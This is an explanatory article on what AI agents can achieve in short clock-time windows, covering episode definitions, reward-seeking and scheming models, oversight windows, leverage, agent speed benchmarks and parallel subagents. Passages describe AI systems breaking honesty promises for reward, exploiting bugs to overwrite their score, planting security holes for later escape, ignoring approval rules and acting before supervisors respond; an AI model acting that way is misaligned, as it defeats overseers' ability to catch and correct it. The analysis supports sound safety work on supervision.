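# What an AI agent can do in minutes or hours: machine speed, parallel subagents and short-window leverage

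## Episodes, clocks and what counts as leverage

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out with a tool and uses the result to choose the next one. People use agents to write software, sort customer-service requests and book restaurants. Agents often work faster than people do, and an operator can start many copies at once, so an agent and its copies can do days or weeks of human work in a short stretch of clock time. Anyone who supervises an agent needs to know how much it could do to computer systems, money and people in that time. The answer is also disputed in AI safety, where a common reassurance about one kind of misaligned AI (an AI with aims its developers did not intend) is that it cares only about a short period and cannot gain much within it.

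That reassurance is hard to judge until "short" has a clear meaning, and the word turns out to have several.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text (the prompt) to the model. The model generates either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. Bolin calls everything from the user's request to that message one turn, and a single turn may include hundreds of tool calls.

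A step that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it, so much of any agent's work must be done in sequence. The prompt also grows with every pass, and each model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so the text limit does not set a firm limit on how long an agent can keep going.

What an agent can affect depends on its tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. The same loop that lists files in a folder can send a payment if somebody has connected a payment tool.

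### Two meanings of "episode"

Developers improve these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or an automated grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, and the stretch of activity that one score covers is, loosely, called an episode.

The loose definition can mislead. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a book-length report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, separates two concepts. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural-looking unit the developers choose to call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The *incentivised episode* is the span of time that training actually pushes the model to optimise over. It runs from the model's action to the last point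 at which the consequences of that action affect how training adjusts the model, because training has no direct way to penalise the model for ignoring what happens later. If a training run starts on 1 January and finishes on 1 July, no consequence more than six months after an action can have shaped the model, so the incentivised episode lasts at most six months and may be far shorter.

The two often coincide, since developers tend to cut training into units that start afresh. But they can differ, as Carlsmith shows with a simple game. Each day an agent either takes one point of reward or gives ten points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. If training nevertheless pushes the agent to give the points away, the incentivised episode is longer than a day.

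Whether training does so depends on the algorithm. Krueger and colleagues tried the game on simple agents in 2020. Carlsmith reports that agents learned to take the point under a basic policy-gradient method, which directly makes rewarded actions more probable. Under Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, some agents came to cooperate almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm is designed to ignore reward on later days. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that an agent in the habit of cooperating usually starts the day with ten points left by its predecessor, which keeps its running average for "cooperate" high, so it continues to cooperate.

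Selection can lengthen an episode too. Suppose developers let 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keep only the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the final one then has an advantage, even if the developers define each game as a separate episode. Developers who later edit the rewards for old episodes may also lengthen those episodes without meaning to, because they give the model an incentive to influence whether anyone changes the recorded rewards.

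*Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. This definition is easier to apply to agents. An episode need not match one transcript, the log of a single run of the loop. If a model does a task and then checks its own work, and developers score the check separately, the work and the check are distinct episodes. Several transcripts may also feed one shared score, as could happen when an agent splits a task among copies of itself and a grader marks only the combined result. Forty copies working for ten minutes can therefore all be inside one episode, so an episode's duration is a poor guide to how much it contains.

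The episode lengths developers actually choose are harder to establish. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence alignment and safety team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that developers would not run reinforcement learning over year-long stretches, but perhaps over "a week or a month at most". He was speaking for himself and giving an informed expectation, not disclosing any developer's training set-up. A month is still a long time for an agent that can take several steps a minute.

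### The reward-on-the-episode seeker

A model can score well in training because its aims match the task or because it aims for the score itself. Carlsmith calls a model a *reward-on-the-episode seeker* if it aims for a high score on the current episode as an end in itself, and for nothing after that episode. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce such a model, because strengthening rewarded actions does not determine which aim, if any, the model ends up with.

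The words "on the episode" exclude a model that wants to maximise its reward over all time from the definition. If such a model performed well in training as a way to gain power later, Carlsmith would call it a schemer. Training over short periods can still produce long-term goals. A model that practises collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting gold coins for ever, and that goal could serve it well within the ten minutes.

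Episode length seems to matter because a reward-on-the-episode seeker has no reason to support a plan that brings reward only after the episode ends. In Carlsmith's example, if any AI would need at least six months to seize control of its own reward process, a model with a shorter episode has no incentive to try.

Partly for this reason, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that the wider family of models that aim to do well in training is in many ways safer than classic schemers but still warrants substantial concern.

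Some evidence suggests that training produces a general form of reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They took two copies of the same version and trained one on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete some coding work. With a version from earlier in the run, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage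 points to 78. The trend was also upward across a set of 14 coding tests, though its strength varied between tests.

The experiment supports only part of the definition, however. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. A broken promise within one task also doesn't show how far ahead the model looks. The results make reward-seekers much less hypothetical than they were when Carlsmith wrote, but they leave open whether the models seek reward only within the episode, which the reassurance requires.

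### Three ways to measure length

The length of an episode can be measured in at least three ways. *Wall-clock time* is the time elapsed from the first action to the last. The *number of steps* is the number of passes through the loop. *Human-equivalent time* is how long a skilled person would need to do the same work.

Suppose a small firm gives an agent 400 invoices to check against the bank statement. The agent takes one three-second step per invoice, so it finishes in twenty minutes. A bookkeeper who spends three minutes on each invoice would need twenty hours. This episode is short in wall-clock time but long in steps and in human-equivalent time. Dividing human-equivalent time by wall-clock time gives the speed-up, which here is a factor of 60.

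One invoice is missing, and the firm asks the agent to get it. The agent emails the supplier, a clerk there replies eighteen hours later, and the agent files the attachment. The three steps amount to perhaps ten minutes of a bookkeeper's effort, spread over most of a day. The speed-up has fallen to about a hundredth, although the agent is as fast as it was that morning. A faster model would have saved the firm only a few seconds, because almost all of those eighteen hours are *external waiting time*, time spent waiting for people, institutions, machines or physical processes that the agent cannot hurry.

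(The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Speed-up belongs to a task and an agent together, so a single number for how much faster AI is than people does not mean much.)

Writers on the subject move between these measures and don't always say so. Carlsmith's six months are calendar time. Redwood Research counts steps, asking whether an episode contains enough actions to carry out a takeover before anyone administers the reward. The best-known measurements of what agents can do, from the research organisation METR, are in human-equivalent time, which readers easily mistake for running time. When Anthropic published its study in February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, the median turn had a running time of about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand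 ran longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, since METR's figure describes how hard the task is and not how long the model ran.

How reassuring a short episode is depends on which clock people mean. A developer who keeps episodes under an hour of wall-clock time puts a real limit on tasks that involve waiting for a clerk, but a much weaker one on work that consists of reading, writing code and trying things out.

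### The window

Agents rarely have a whole episode to themselves, because people are watching or could be. An agent's *window* is the wall-clock time before its episode ends or people respond effectively, whichever comes first.

The end of the episode restrains only an agent that cares about nothing that happens after it. A schemer, or an agent that a criminal is using, will carry on past that point if it can. An effective human response restrains any agent, whatever its aims.

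Wall-clock time is the right measure here because people need time to notice that something is wrong, understand it and get the means to stop it. If an employee spots a strange payment within a minute but has to wait until Monday for a manager who can freeze the account, the window stays open until Monday. The same agent with the same tools may have a window of thirty seconds on a weekday afternoon, when an engineer is at the screen, and eight hours on a Saturday night. Whether a window is short therefore depends on how much the agent can do before people can stop it, not on a fixed number of minutes. In practice, the window shrinks if people respond faster or the agent works more slowly.

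Claude Code by default asks its user to approve each action. In Anthropic's data, new users run about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, and users with around 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step in advance to watching and stepping in when needed, which seems fair. But the change lengthens the window in which an agent can do harm, from almost nothing when a person approves each action first (assuming they read what they approve) to that person's reaction time when they only watch.

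Supervision also declines as tasks get more complex. On Anthropic's general service for developers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. None of these figures measures how quickly people would catch an agent doing harm. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction, or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, which doesn't show that they would notice an agent stealing.

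### What counts as leverage

*Leverage* is control over systems, money or people that lets an agent bring about more than its own direct actions would. Examples include an administrator's password, a bank balance, or a person who will do what the agent asks. Most disagreements about what an agent could gain in an hour come from confusing cases that four distinctions separate.

One distinction is between control and damage. Slashing a delivery van's tyres will stop it, but driving it away takes the keys. Damage is usually quicker and requires less understanding of the target, but a wrecked system has no further use. The threat of wrecking it, however, can sometimes be used to extract something from its owner. Control can also be narrow. In Redwood Research's example, a reward-seeker might exploit a software bug that lets it overwrite its own score, and control over that one number would fully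 achieve its goal.

Preparation can also take much longer than execution. A burglar may watch a house for three weeks, waiting for the owners to go on holiday, and then be inside for four minutes. Accounts of very fast attacks often count only the execution. Whether an agent can do the whole job within its window depends on what the preparation involves. It may be able to read and plan far faster than a person, but it cannot shorten the wait for an outside event. Somebody else may also have done the preparation already. Carlsmith describes preparation he calls early undermining, in which an AI that is still too weak to escape human control plants a security hole in its developer's code for later use. A schemer has a motive to do this, but a reward-on-the-episode seeker mostly does not if the escape would come after its episode.

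It also matters whether anyone can undo the action, as a shop can by refunding a wrong charge. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is only partly reassuring, because 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions. A Claude model also made those judgements one call at a time, and a series of individually reversible steps may add up to something nobody can reverse. Reversibility often has a deadline too. A bank may be able to recall a payment this afternoon but not next week, so a slow response can make a recoverable loss permanent.

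Finally, some effects end with the window and others outlast it. A house guest who copies a key instead of just borrowing it can come back months after the visit. A lasting effect may still be reversible, since the owner can change the lock, but the copy works until the owner thinks to do that. A reward-on-the-episode seeker places no value on a lasting effect in itself, but it can still leave people with one if, for example, it copies a key to get through a door during its episode.

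The question is which kinds of leverage over systems, money and people an AI agent can gain within a short window.

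## How much one agent does per hour of clock time

What an agent can gain in a window depends partly on how much work it does in that time. An agent's *serial speed* is the human-equivalent work it does per hour of wall-clock time when it works alone, taking one step after another. For a finished task, serial speed and speed-up are the same number. If an agent takes one hour to write a program that would take an engineer ten hours, its serial speed on that job is ten. Running more agents at once can raise the total work done, but each agent must still complete its own steps in sequence.

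### Where the time goes

An agent's wall-clock time has three parts. The agent spends some of it generating text, both its reasoning and the commands it sends to tools. It spends some running those tools, and a four-minute test suite takes just as long when an agent starts it as when a person does. It spends the rest waiting on something external, such as a colleague's decision on whether to approve a change.

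Faster generation shortens only the time an agent spends generating text. Suppose an agent repairs an online shop's checkout page in an hour, spending 4 minutes generating text, 6 minutes running tests and 50 minutes waiting for someone to approve the repair. A model that generates text ten times as fast cuts the 4 minutes to 24 seconds, but the job still takes more than 56 minutes. If nobody has to approve the repair, the faster model cuts the job from 10 minutes to 6.4, making it about 1.6 times as fast.

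In general, if generation takes up a share *g* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − *g*) + *g* / *s*)

times as fast. Even instant generation can't do better than 1 / (1 − *g*), so a task that is half generation can at most double in speed.

Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, a Czech article on Amazon's new chips, describes two phases of generation. The model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its reply one token at a time. (A token is a short chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) Many speed improvements help only with the second phase. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, for example, makes the same model generate up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second for a higher price, but Anthropic does not promise a shorter wait for the first token. An agent has that wait at every step, so a job of several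 hundred short steps gains less from the faster mode than a single long answer does.

### How fast models generate text

Someone who types 45 words a minute produces about one token per second. A typical adult reads around 240 words a minute, or a little over five tokens per second.

Frontier models at their ordinary speed write fifty to seventy times as fast as that typist, according to the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the launch of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's fast mode, described in *Fast mode for API Customers*, runs at up to 2.5 times the usual speed, the same factor as Anthropic's.

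Going much faster takes different hardware or a lot of engineering. A model produces one token at a time because each token depends on those before it, and for every token the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) from memory. Conventional graphics processors keep the weights in memory outside the chip. The chipmaker Cerebras (2026) explains that as models grow, moving the weights becomes a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. Adding processors lets an operator serve more users, but it doesn't necessarily speed up any one answer, because the processors have to keep synchronising. Cerebras uses an entire silicon wafer as one chip, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the processing cores. It spreads a large model over several wafers, and only intermediate results travel between them.

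OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that selected customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol on this hardware, at up to 14 times the standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* had already reported a similar speed for Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) claims a slightly higher speed on ordinary graphics processors, at three times the normal price. Amazon reports the highest speed, for a coding model called Ergo that runs partly on a new chip with built-in fast memory. Amazon has offered that system in a limited preview since 1 December 2026.

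| | Tokens per second | Words per minute (approximate) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 1 | 45 | |
| Person reading | 5 | 240 | |
| Claude Opus 5, standard speed | 53 | 2,400 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard speed | 69 | 3,100 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 | VentureBeat |
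| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, UltraSpeed | over 1,000 | 45,000 | Xiaomi |
| Ergo on Amazon's new chips | up to 2,200 | 99,000 | Computertrends |

At the speed Amazon gives, a model writes about a novel's worth of text every minute. Comparing this with a typist's speed overstates the model's advantage, because much of what a model generates is reasoning on the way to an answer, while people do most of their thinking without typing it. The fastest figures are also mostly companies' claims about their own products, and several are maximum speeds.

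### From faster text to faster work

Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on whole tasks in Ultrafast and standard modes. On a sample of legal, financial and engineering work from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic office tasks, the model finished 5.6 times as fast in Ultrafast mode. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems where nearly all the work is reasoning, it finished 6.9 times as fast. These gains are only about half the advertised gain in token speed.

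The formula turns these results into a rough estimate of how the time divides. If generation was 14 times as fast throughout, it took up about 88% of the original time on the office tasks and 92% on the exam questions. Everything else took the other 12% of the time on the office tasks. It takes up nearly two-thirds of the time in the faster runs, and because of it, even instant generation would make the original tasks less than nine times as fast. If generation sped up by less than 14 times, everything else took a smaller share of the original time and there is more room for improvement. These are a vendor's own tests, though. Benchmark tasks also involve little waiting for other people, so generation probably takes up a smaller share of many real jobs.

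Models differ about as much in the amount of text they need for a task as in their speed. In a comparison published in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 achieved the same overall score, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. At equal generation speeds, Astra would spend about a third as long generating text. On GDPval tasks, Astra took 24 turns, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable. Astra also scored somewhat worse than Sol on those tasks, so some of Sol's extra turns may have been useful.

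A concise model can still be slow. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* gives an average of 19.1 minutes per task for the model at its highest reasoning setting, while the median for comparable models is 12.5 minutes. Astra generated about a quarter fewer tokens than the median model. The time a task takes depends on tokens per task, tokens per second, and the time spent on everything other than generating tokens.

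Current agents are slow at operating a computer through its screen, because they have to look at the screen, decide where to click, click, and look again to see what happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task for that model and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this kind of computer use. Those figures come from simulations of the delays involved. They suggest that an agent with a direct software connection to a bank could do a lot more in ten minutes than an agent using the same model that has to click through the bank's website.

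Models may also come to need less written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* tested Astra on 37 sets of problems without letting it write out its reasoning first ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). On 31 of the sets, the model had to answer in a single pass, the computation that normally produces one token. Astra got at least 98% right on 10 of the 37 sets, up from 4 for the earlier GPT-5.5. If this continues, agents could take some steps faster on the hardware they already use, but would leave less written reasoning for a supervisor to read.

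### Rebuilding a program in 14 hours

Measuring an agent's speed-up requires comparing the time it takes to finish a job with the time a person would need. The best-known recent example of such a comparison comes from *MirrorCode*, a test of long programming tasks that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR.

In each MirrorCode task, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program with any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. The agent can run commands, edit files and score its work against the example tests any number of times. Epoch then moves the finished code to a separate environment without the original program and runs hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of these tests are new to the agent. A task counts as solved only if the output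 matches the original's exactly on every test.

One of the targets is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing on an obscure command for editing dates. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI help would need between 2 and 17 weeks.

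At 40 working hours a week, the engineer's 2 to 17 weeks come to 80 to 680 hours of work. Dividing by the agent's 14 hours gives a speed-up of about 6 to 49 times. In calendar time, at 168 hours a week, the engineer would take 336 to 2,856 hours, and the speed-up becomes about 24 to 204 times. The second range is 4.2 times the first because it includes the evenings and weekends, when the engineer stops working and the agent doesn't.

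Calendar time is the better measure for a customer who wants to know when the program will be ready. For a window of an hour or two, the working-hours range is better, because a person can also work for an hour without stopping. By that measure, Opus 4.7 did between most of a working day and rather more than a working week of engineering in an average hour. It didn't produce a usable part of the program every hour, though, and after the first hour there might have been nothing that ran.

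Writing out the final program must have taken only a small part of the 14 hours. If a line of code averages 12 tokens and the model generated 50 tokens per second (both are assumptions), 16,000 lines take a little over an hour. The agent would have spent the rest trying out the original, reasoning, running tests and rewriting. A typist would need more than fifty hours just to type the same code, which helps explain why even the low estimate for a human engineer is two weeks.

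The speed-up is a rough estimate, and most of its range comes from the wide range in the human figure. The target programs are also open source, so the original code was probably in the model's training data, and the model may be partly reproducing it from memory. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs where it found none and failed on some where it found them, which suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results. Epoch AI says it can't rule out that memorisation helped, but it expects the abilities to carry over to unfamiliar programs.

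The task also suits an agent unusually well because it comes with an exact specification and instant feedback. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of the target programs break down into many small, standard functions with little overall design. METR seems to share some of that concern. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong post, a reply that appears to come from METR's staff describes MirrorCode as less representative than they had hoped when they looked for longer tasks to add to their own. So gotree is good evidence of what an agent can do in a day when the goal is precise and results are easy to check, but much weaker evidence of what it can do in an hour inside an unfamiliar company's network.

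Another MirrorCode run, on one of the largest tasks, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human involvement. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model fully solved any task in the largest size category, so the run may well not have produced a complete program. Even if it had, the speed-up could have been modest. If an engineer would have needed three months, or about 520 working hours, the agent's 456 hours would have been only slightly fewer, and its advantage would have come almost entirely from working nights and weekends.

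The 19-day run cost less than $6 an hour, compared with about $18 an hour for gotree. The agent may have spent more of its time waiting for commands to finish, though a cheaper model would also lower the hourly cost. Epoch's regular leaderboard now stops every attempt after seven days.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR calculates its time horizons from how long tasks take humans, so the horizons don't measure how fast an agent works.

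Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR arrives at the figure. They timed skilled professionals on most of their 170 tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. A short one is picking out a file of a certain type (three seconds), and a long one is speeding up a trading simulator (eight hours). They then ran each AI model about eight times per task and recorded whether it succeeded. Finally they fitted a curve to the results:

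probability of success = σ((log *h* − log *t*) · β)

Here *t* is how long the task typically took the people who succeeded at it, and β sets how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it gives exactly one half when its input is zero. The input is zero when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the length of task at which the model has a 50% chance of success, called its 50% time horizon. The formula doesn't include the agent's own running time, so two models with the same horizon could take ten minutes and ten hours on the same task.

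METR puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours of human work, one of the last estimates well inside the range it can measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) raised an earlier estimate by 11% when the tasks changed, and *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a later correction that lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The tasks are becoming too easy to measure newer models, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

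A horizon is still useful for thinking about windows when paired with a speed. The horizon indicates how large a job an agent can manage, and the serial speed indicates how much of that job fits into an hour. An agent with a five-hour horizon and a tenfold speed-up could attempt a five-hour job in about thirty minutes, with an even chance of success.

### People and agents on the same job

Timing both a person and an agent directly avoids the guesswork in Epoch's human estimate. Anthropic did something close to this with a four-legged robot in Project Fetch, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in his newsletter (*Import AI 466*). In August 2025, people with Claude's help took 181 minutes to get the robot through a series of tasks, and were about twice as effective as people without it. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of them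 without people in 9 minutes and 35 seconds.

That makes the agent about 19 times as fast, within the working-hours range for gotree. The comparison favors the agent in one respect, because it left one task unfinished (it couldn't return a ball to its starting point, which people had also struggled to do). But the agent worked without human help, while the people had an AI to help them.

The robot moves no faster for an agent than for a person. Opus 4.7 finished nearly everything in under ten minutes, so the robot's movements can't have required much more than that, and the people must have spent most of their three hours working out how to control it. Physical equipment therefore slows an agent down a lot only when the equipment itself accounts for most of the time a task takes.

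An agent's speed advantage also depends on who it is compared with. Kwa and colleagues had different people fix problems in METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent 20 times as fast as the contractors would be only 1.1 to 4 times as fast as the maintainers. An agent that tries to gain control of an unfamiliar system may therefore be far faster than another outsider but have much less of a lead over the system's defenders, who often know it well. Defenders can use fast models too. OpenAI's engineers already use Ultrafast mode to read logs and find the causes of faults during outages.

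### Errors and retries

Speed-ups usually describe successful runs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent starts again after every failure, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode tasks. At that rate, a 14-hour job would take about 25 hours on average, and the speed-up would fall from 6–49× to 3–27×. In practice, though, models solve the small programs reliably and fail on some large ones every time, so retrying will not help with a hard enough job.

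Kwa and colleagues also calculated the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and it was four to six times shorter than the length they complete half the time. For OpenAI's o3, which has a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, that means tasks of roughly 20 to 30 minutes. When an agent needs to succeed on the first try, the tasks it can handle are therefore much shorter than its 50% horizon.

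How an agent fails also affects how much time it loses. In a sample of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, which can use up all the available time without producing a result. In 32 failed runs by the later model o1, only 2 failed that way, but 16 failed because the model gave up too early. The o1 failures were on harder tasks, since it solved more of the easy ones. Giving up early leaves time for another attempt if someone notices that the agent has stopped.

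Noticing a mistake is often the difficult part. In MirrorCode, an agent can run the visible tests and learn within moments that something is wrong. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to seek out information it needs. On such tasks, an agent can quickly do a lot of work that it later has to undo. If a person has to check the result, the speed-up also depends on how soon that person does so.

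When failure only wastes time, a fast agent can fail several times and still finish sooner than a person. Five attempts at gotree would take 70 hours, less than the 80 working hours in the lowest estimate for an engineer. This advantage disappears if the first mistake prevents a second attempt. An agent that guesses a password wrongly may lock the account, and one that sends a clumsy message to an employee may make the whole office suspicious.

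## What parallel subagents add, and where they stop helping

To get more done in the same hour, an operator can run several agents at once, and many agents can do this themselves by starting more instances of their model, called subagents. The agent that divides the task and combines the results is called the orchestrator. A team of subagents finishes some jobs several times faster than one agent would, but does worse than one agent on others.

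### How an orchestrator divides a job

Suppose a café chain asks an agent to compare the prices and delivery terms of 40 coffee suppliers. The agent, acting as orchestrator, splits the job by supplier and writes instructions for each part. It starts each subagent with a tool call, and the harness opens a new loop whose prompt contains the instructions but not the rest of the orchestrator's history. All 40 subagents work at the same time. Each returns a short answer, the harness adds the answers to the orchestrator's prompt, and the orchestrator writes the comparison. If an answer is missing or looks wrong, the orchestrator can start another round of subagents.

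(Agents can also coordinate without an orchestrator, as about 1,200 of them did during the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.)

Suppose the planning takes 4 minutes, each supplier 5 minutes and the final comparison 6 minutes. The *total work* is the sum of all the agents' working time, here 210 minutes, which is also how long one agent would take alone. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, here the planning, one supplier and the comparison, which take 15 minutes. Forty subagents therefore make the job 14 times as fast, and 80 would make it no faster unless the orchestrator could split the work on a single supplier.

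The job can't finish until the slowest subagent does. If one supplier's prices are in a badly scanned catalogue that takes 20 minutes to read, the whole job takes 30 minutes, even though 39 of the 40 subagents finished long before.

### Amdahl's law

The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share *f* of the total work can't be split, and *n* agents divide the rest evenly, the team finishes

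1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *n*)

times as fast as one agent. This number is the parallel speed-up. The formula is the same one that limits the gain from faster text generation, with extra agents in place of a faster model. In the coffee example, *f* is 10 minutes out of 210, or about 5%, and 40 subagents give the same factor of 14.

| Share that can't be split | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
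|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× | 20× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5.0× | 5× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

If a fifth of the work can't be split, ten agents get most of the possible time savings, and another 990 add little.

The part of a task that can't be split among subagents is often work that a person does. The Decoder, in its account of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. An agent that doesn't wait for approval, either because it's allowed to proceed without it or because it ignores the rule requiring it, avoids this delay.

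### Training an orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the most detailed public account of how a developer trains a model to use subagents. It describes Agent Swarm, a system in which an orchestrator decides for itself how many subagents to start, when to start them and what each should do.

Moonshot measures the length of a run in *critical steps*. It divides the run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in a single step, and may start a group of subagents that work in parallel. The length of the stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent, and the length of the run is the sum over all stages:

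critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's stepsₜ + maxᵢ subagent *i*'s stepsₜ)

Suppose an orchestrator spends one step starting three subagents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, then one step starting two more that take 8 and 9, and then one step writing its answer. The agents take 72 steps in all, but only 31 + 10 + 1 = 42 are critical, because only the longest subagent in each group counts. Splitting the 30-step job into two equal halves would cut the critical steps to 27, but splitting the 10-step job wouldn't reduce them because the 30-step job would still have to finish.

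During training, Moonshot limits critical steps rather than total steps. It picks tasks that are hard to finish in time when done one step at a time, such as searching many separate sources or downloading many files. The prompts contain no instruction to use subagents.

This wasn't enough on its own. Orchestrators tended to fall into what Moonshot calls *serial collapse*, doing everything themselves even though they could start subagents. Feedback from a team is late and noisy, so a model that is still bad at delegating has little reason to practise it. Moonshot therefore added two terms to the reward:

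reward = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The last term scores the final result. The *parallel* term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, which counters serial collapse. The orchestrator could also earn this reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the *finish* term rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so the reward eventually depends only on the quality of the result.

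Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers like the output of any other tool. Moonshot says that training the orchestrator and subagents together is unstable, and that it's hard to know which subagents to reward, because a good final answer doesn't prove that every one of them did well.

### What a 4.5-fold speed-up implies

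Moonshot advertises that Kimi can use up to 100 subagents and over 1,500 tool calls, with results "4.5x faster than sequential execution". (A later version, Kimi K2.6, raised the limit to 300 subagents.) The 4.5x figure comes from WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from many sources. Moonshot measured how long a swarm of subagents and a single agent each took to reach a given score. The swarm was 3 times as fast at the lowest target score and 4.5 times as fast at the highest.

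If 100 subagents produced the 4.5-fold speed-up, Amdahl's law gives *f* ≈ 21%, so about a fifth of the work behaved as though it could not be split. On the same assumption, 300 subagents would give a 4.6-fold speed-up, and no number of subagents could give more than 4.7.

The assumption is doubtful, though. The 100 is a maximum, and Moonshot's report doesn't connect it to the WideSearch timings. The share falls to 14% if the orchestrator used 10 subagents on average, and to about 3% if it used 5, in which case a larger team might have been much faster. A share calculated this way also includes time spent waiting for the slowest subagent, not just planning and merging.

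Moonshot's claim that the swarm's running time stays nearly constant as the target rises seems overstated. Between the lowest and highest targets, the swarm's time grew from 0.6 to 1.6 on the report's scale, while the single agent's grew about fourfold, from 1.8 to just over 7.

Agent Swarm improved the results as well as the speed. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the score rose from 60.6% for a single agent to 78.4%. Much of this gain may come from saving space in the orchestrator's prompt rather than from parallel work. Each subagent has its own prompt, so the orchestrator's fills up more slowly. A single agent that discarded old history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%.

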